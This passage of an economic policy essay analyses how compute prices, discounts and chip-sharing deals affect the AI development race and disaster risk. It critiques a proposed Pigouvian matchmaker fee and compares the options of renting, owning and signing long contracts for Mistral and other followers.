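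Here *p* is a developer's performance, which determines its chance of winning, and *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its spending is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger model safe.

For identical developers, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper compute leads a developer to double both *x* and *y*. Its safety odds are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ):

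- If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16%. A developer that had an 80% chance of avoiding disaster now has 77%.
- If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%, and its chance improves from 80% to 83%.

Cheap chips are therefore dangerous only if safety gets harder quickly enough as models improve. The recent trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it does, but one model isn't enough to tell how quickly.

Jensen and colleagues also study discounts for a single developer, like those a cloud company might give to a leading developer it partly owns. A very large discount makes everyone safer, because the favoured developer can win easily and use the rest of its resources for safety. A moderate discount can do harm by making rivals cut corners on safety to keep up.

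The model's results weaken the case for giving chips to the most careful leader. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more careful developer is safer when that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. If the careful developer is instead defined as the one that would suffer more from a disaster, helping its less careful rival is often safer, because the careful developer cuts few corners in response and the rival has less reason to hurry once it is ahead.

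The researchers solved the model by computer for many sets of values but did not prove these results mathematically. They also assume that no developer can leave the race. In practice, a steep price rise might force Mistral to stop training large models while Anthropic paid more and continued.

### A fee for sharing

When two developers share chips, both may build dangerously capable AI sooner. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that would arrange chip-sharing deals, charge for them and spend the money on alignment research. The charge is Pigouvian, meaning that it makes people pay for the harm they cause to others. The proposal is a theoretical model and has not been peer reviewed.

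In the model, each developer has an AI project whose value *V* grows at an average rate μ. It releases the AI when *V* reaches a certain level. The chance that the release is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research beforehand and λ is how fast that research progresses. Sharing raises the partners' combined value by a factor *k*, and they split the gain equally, so they reach the release level sooner and have less time for safety research.

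Kapelko calculates that a deal brings release forward by about 2(*k* − 1)/μ. For equal partners, this is twice what the model implies. The deal raises each partner's value from *V* to *kV*, which ordinary growth would have taken ln(*k*)/μ to do, or about (*k* − 1)/μ for small gains. If sharing adds 10% and μ is 0.5 a year, each partner releases its AI a little over two months early, while Kapelko's formula gives almost five months.

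The mistake seems to come from crediting one developer with both partners' gains. His figure could be right as a total for the two partners if each release carried a separate danger, but he presents it as the reduction in waiting time.

The difference matters because the fee is proportional to the time lost:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × *D* × time lost,

where *D* is the cost of a disaster. Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, τ is three years and *D* is $700 billion. Two partners worth $100 billion each would gain $20 billion by sharing. The corrected fee is about $15 billion, so they would go ahead. Kapelko's formula gives about $31 billion, and they would refuse.

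When partners are unequal, sharing brings the weaker one's release forward much more. If one is worth 100 and the other 20, sharing adds 12 to their total and each gets 6. The stronger partner then releases its AI about six weeks earlier and the weaker one about six months earlier. The weaker partner should like these terms, but the stronger one would probably demand more than half the gain.

Kapelko expects developers to use the matchmaker voluntarily because finding a partner and agreeing terms would otherwise cost too much. But Anthropic and SpaceX made their deal without a matchmaker. If others can do the same, they will avoid the fee, especially when a disaster would do great damage and the fee is therefore high. A government could require them to pay, though Kapelko's aim was to avoid coercion.

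The plan also depends on what the fund pays for. Some alignment research makes models more capable as well as safer. Kapelko shows that if this overlap is too large, arranging more deals can't make up for it. The matchmaker would have to measure the overlap for each project, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

His basic warning applies to real deals, but less strongly when the chips serve customers. Anthropic mostly uses Colossus 1 to answer requests. That may free other chips for training and bring in money for more chips, so it could still indirectly speed up Anthropic's next model.

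### Several suppliers, owned chips or long contracts

Anthropic limits its dependence on SpaceX by also buying compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the data-centre company Fluidstack. Its compute deals over 11 months totalled $517 billion, according to The Information (*How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*). A follower can spread its purchases on a smaller scale, but it will pay higher prices on several small orders than on one large one, and its engineers may have to adapt their software to different chips.

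Scattered chips are also hard to use for a single training run. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Having several suppliers works better for serving customers than for training, because a developer can move that work bit by bit. But having several doesn't help much if they are all American and Washington restricts them together.

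Owning chips costs more at first but can be cheaper later. Mistral wants six times its present computing capacity within a year. Suppose that it needed six clusters like the one that trained Mistral Large 4, or 22,800 processors. The prices here are only illustrative:

| | Rent at $4 per processor-hour | Buy at $50,000 per processor, including the building |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | None | $1.14 billion |
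| Yearly cost | $800 million | $137 million |

Buying would become cheaper than renting after about 21 months, provided that the processors stayed busy and didn't become obsolete first. Mistral has raised enough money to afford this purchase, but at the same price per processor, a cluster the size of Colossus 1 would cost $11 billion, about three times Mistral's latest funding round.

A developer that wants its own large data centre may have to wait years for it to be built. Mistral's sites near Paris and in Sweden would protect it from having to rent computing power from a competitor, but it would still need Nvidia's chips and US permission for their export. Debt could also make Mistral less willing to join a pause, because it would have to repay its loans while some of the chips stood idle.

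A long contract costs less up front and protects a developer against sudden price rises, but the developer may have to keep paying for chips it no longer needs. Anthropic has largely avoided this risk because it has chips available until 2029 and the right to leave after three months. A smaller customer would probably have to choose between a guaranteed supply and an easy exit.

Cursor's experience suggests that followers should read the clause on changes of ownership especially carefully. A follower could ask for terms that let the supplier cancel only if a named competitor buys the follower, and that require the supplier to keep providing new models or chips during the notice period. But no contract would have kept Fable 5 available to foreigners in June, because Anthropic had to obey the government.

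Mistral would probably make the best use of its limited money by owning enough chips to serve its existing customers and renting the rest from at least two companies. If one of those companies cut it off, its next model would be late, but its customers could carry on working.
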